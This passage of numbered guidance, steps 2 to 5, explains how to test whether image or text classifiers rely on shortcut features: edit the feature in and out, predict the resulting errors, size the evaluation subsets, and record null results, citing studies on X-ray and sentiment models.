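2. Intervene on the suspected feature. Insert it where it is absent, remove it where it is present, and make a neutral edit of the same size for comparison. No edit changes only one thing. *UNMASK* (2026), which tests suspected shortcuts in text classifiers by editing the text, notes that features that occur together also disappear together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each of them.
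3. Before looking at the errors, write down which wrong answer the shortcut should produce. Then compare how often that answer occurs with and without the feature, and with an encoder that doesn't match the feature.
4. Count the images that could show the error, not the whole test set. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, the 711 X-rays of patients with a body mass index above 40 gave accuracy to within 0.03, but the share of enlarged hearts that the model found only to within 0.08, because most of these patients didn't have one. Measuring a false positive rate near 40% to within 5 points takes about 370 negative scans. Testing the same images before and after an edit can take far fewer: if every answer that changes gets worse, six changes are enough to make chance unlikely.
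5. Keep a record of the pairs and tests that showed nothing, with the rule for choosing them, so that others can judge how common the match is. A suspicion can also turn out to be harmless. For sentiment classifiers, *UNMASK* found no shortcut that the models actually exploited, and therefore nothing to repair.
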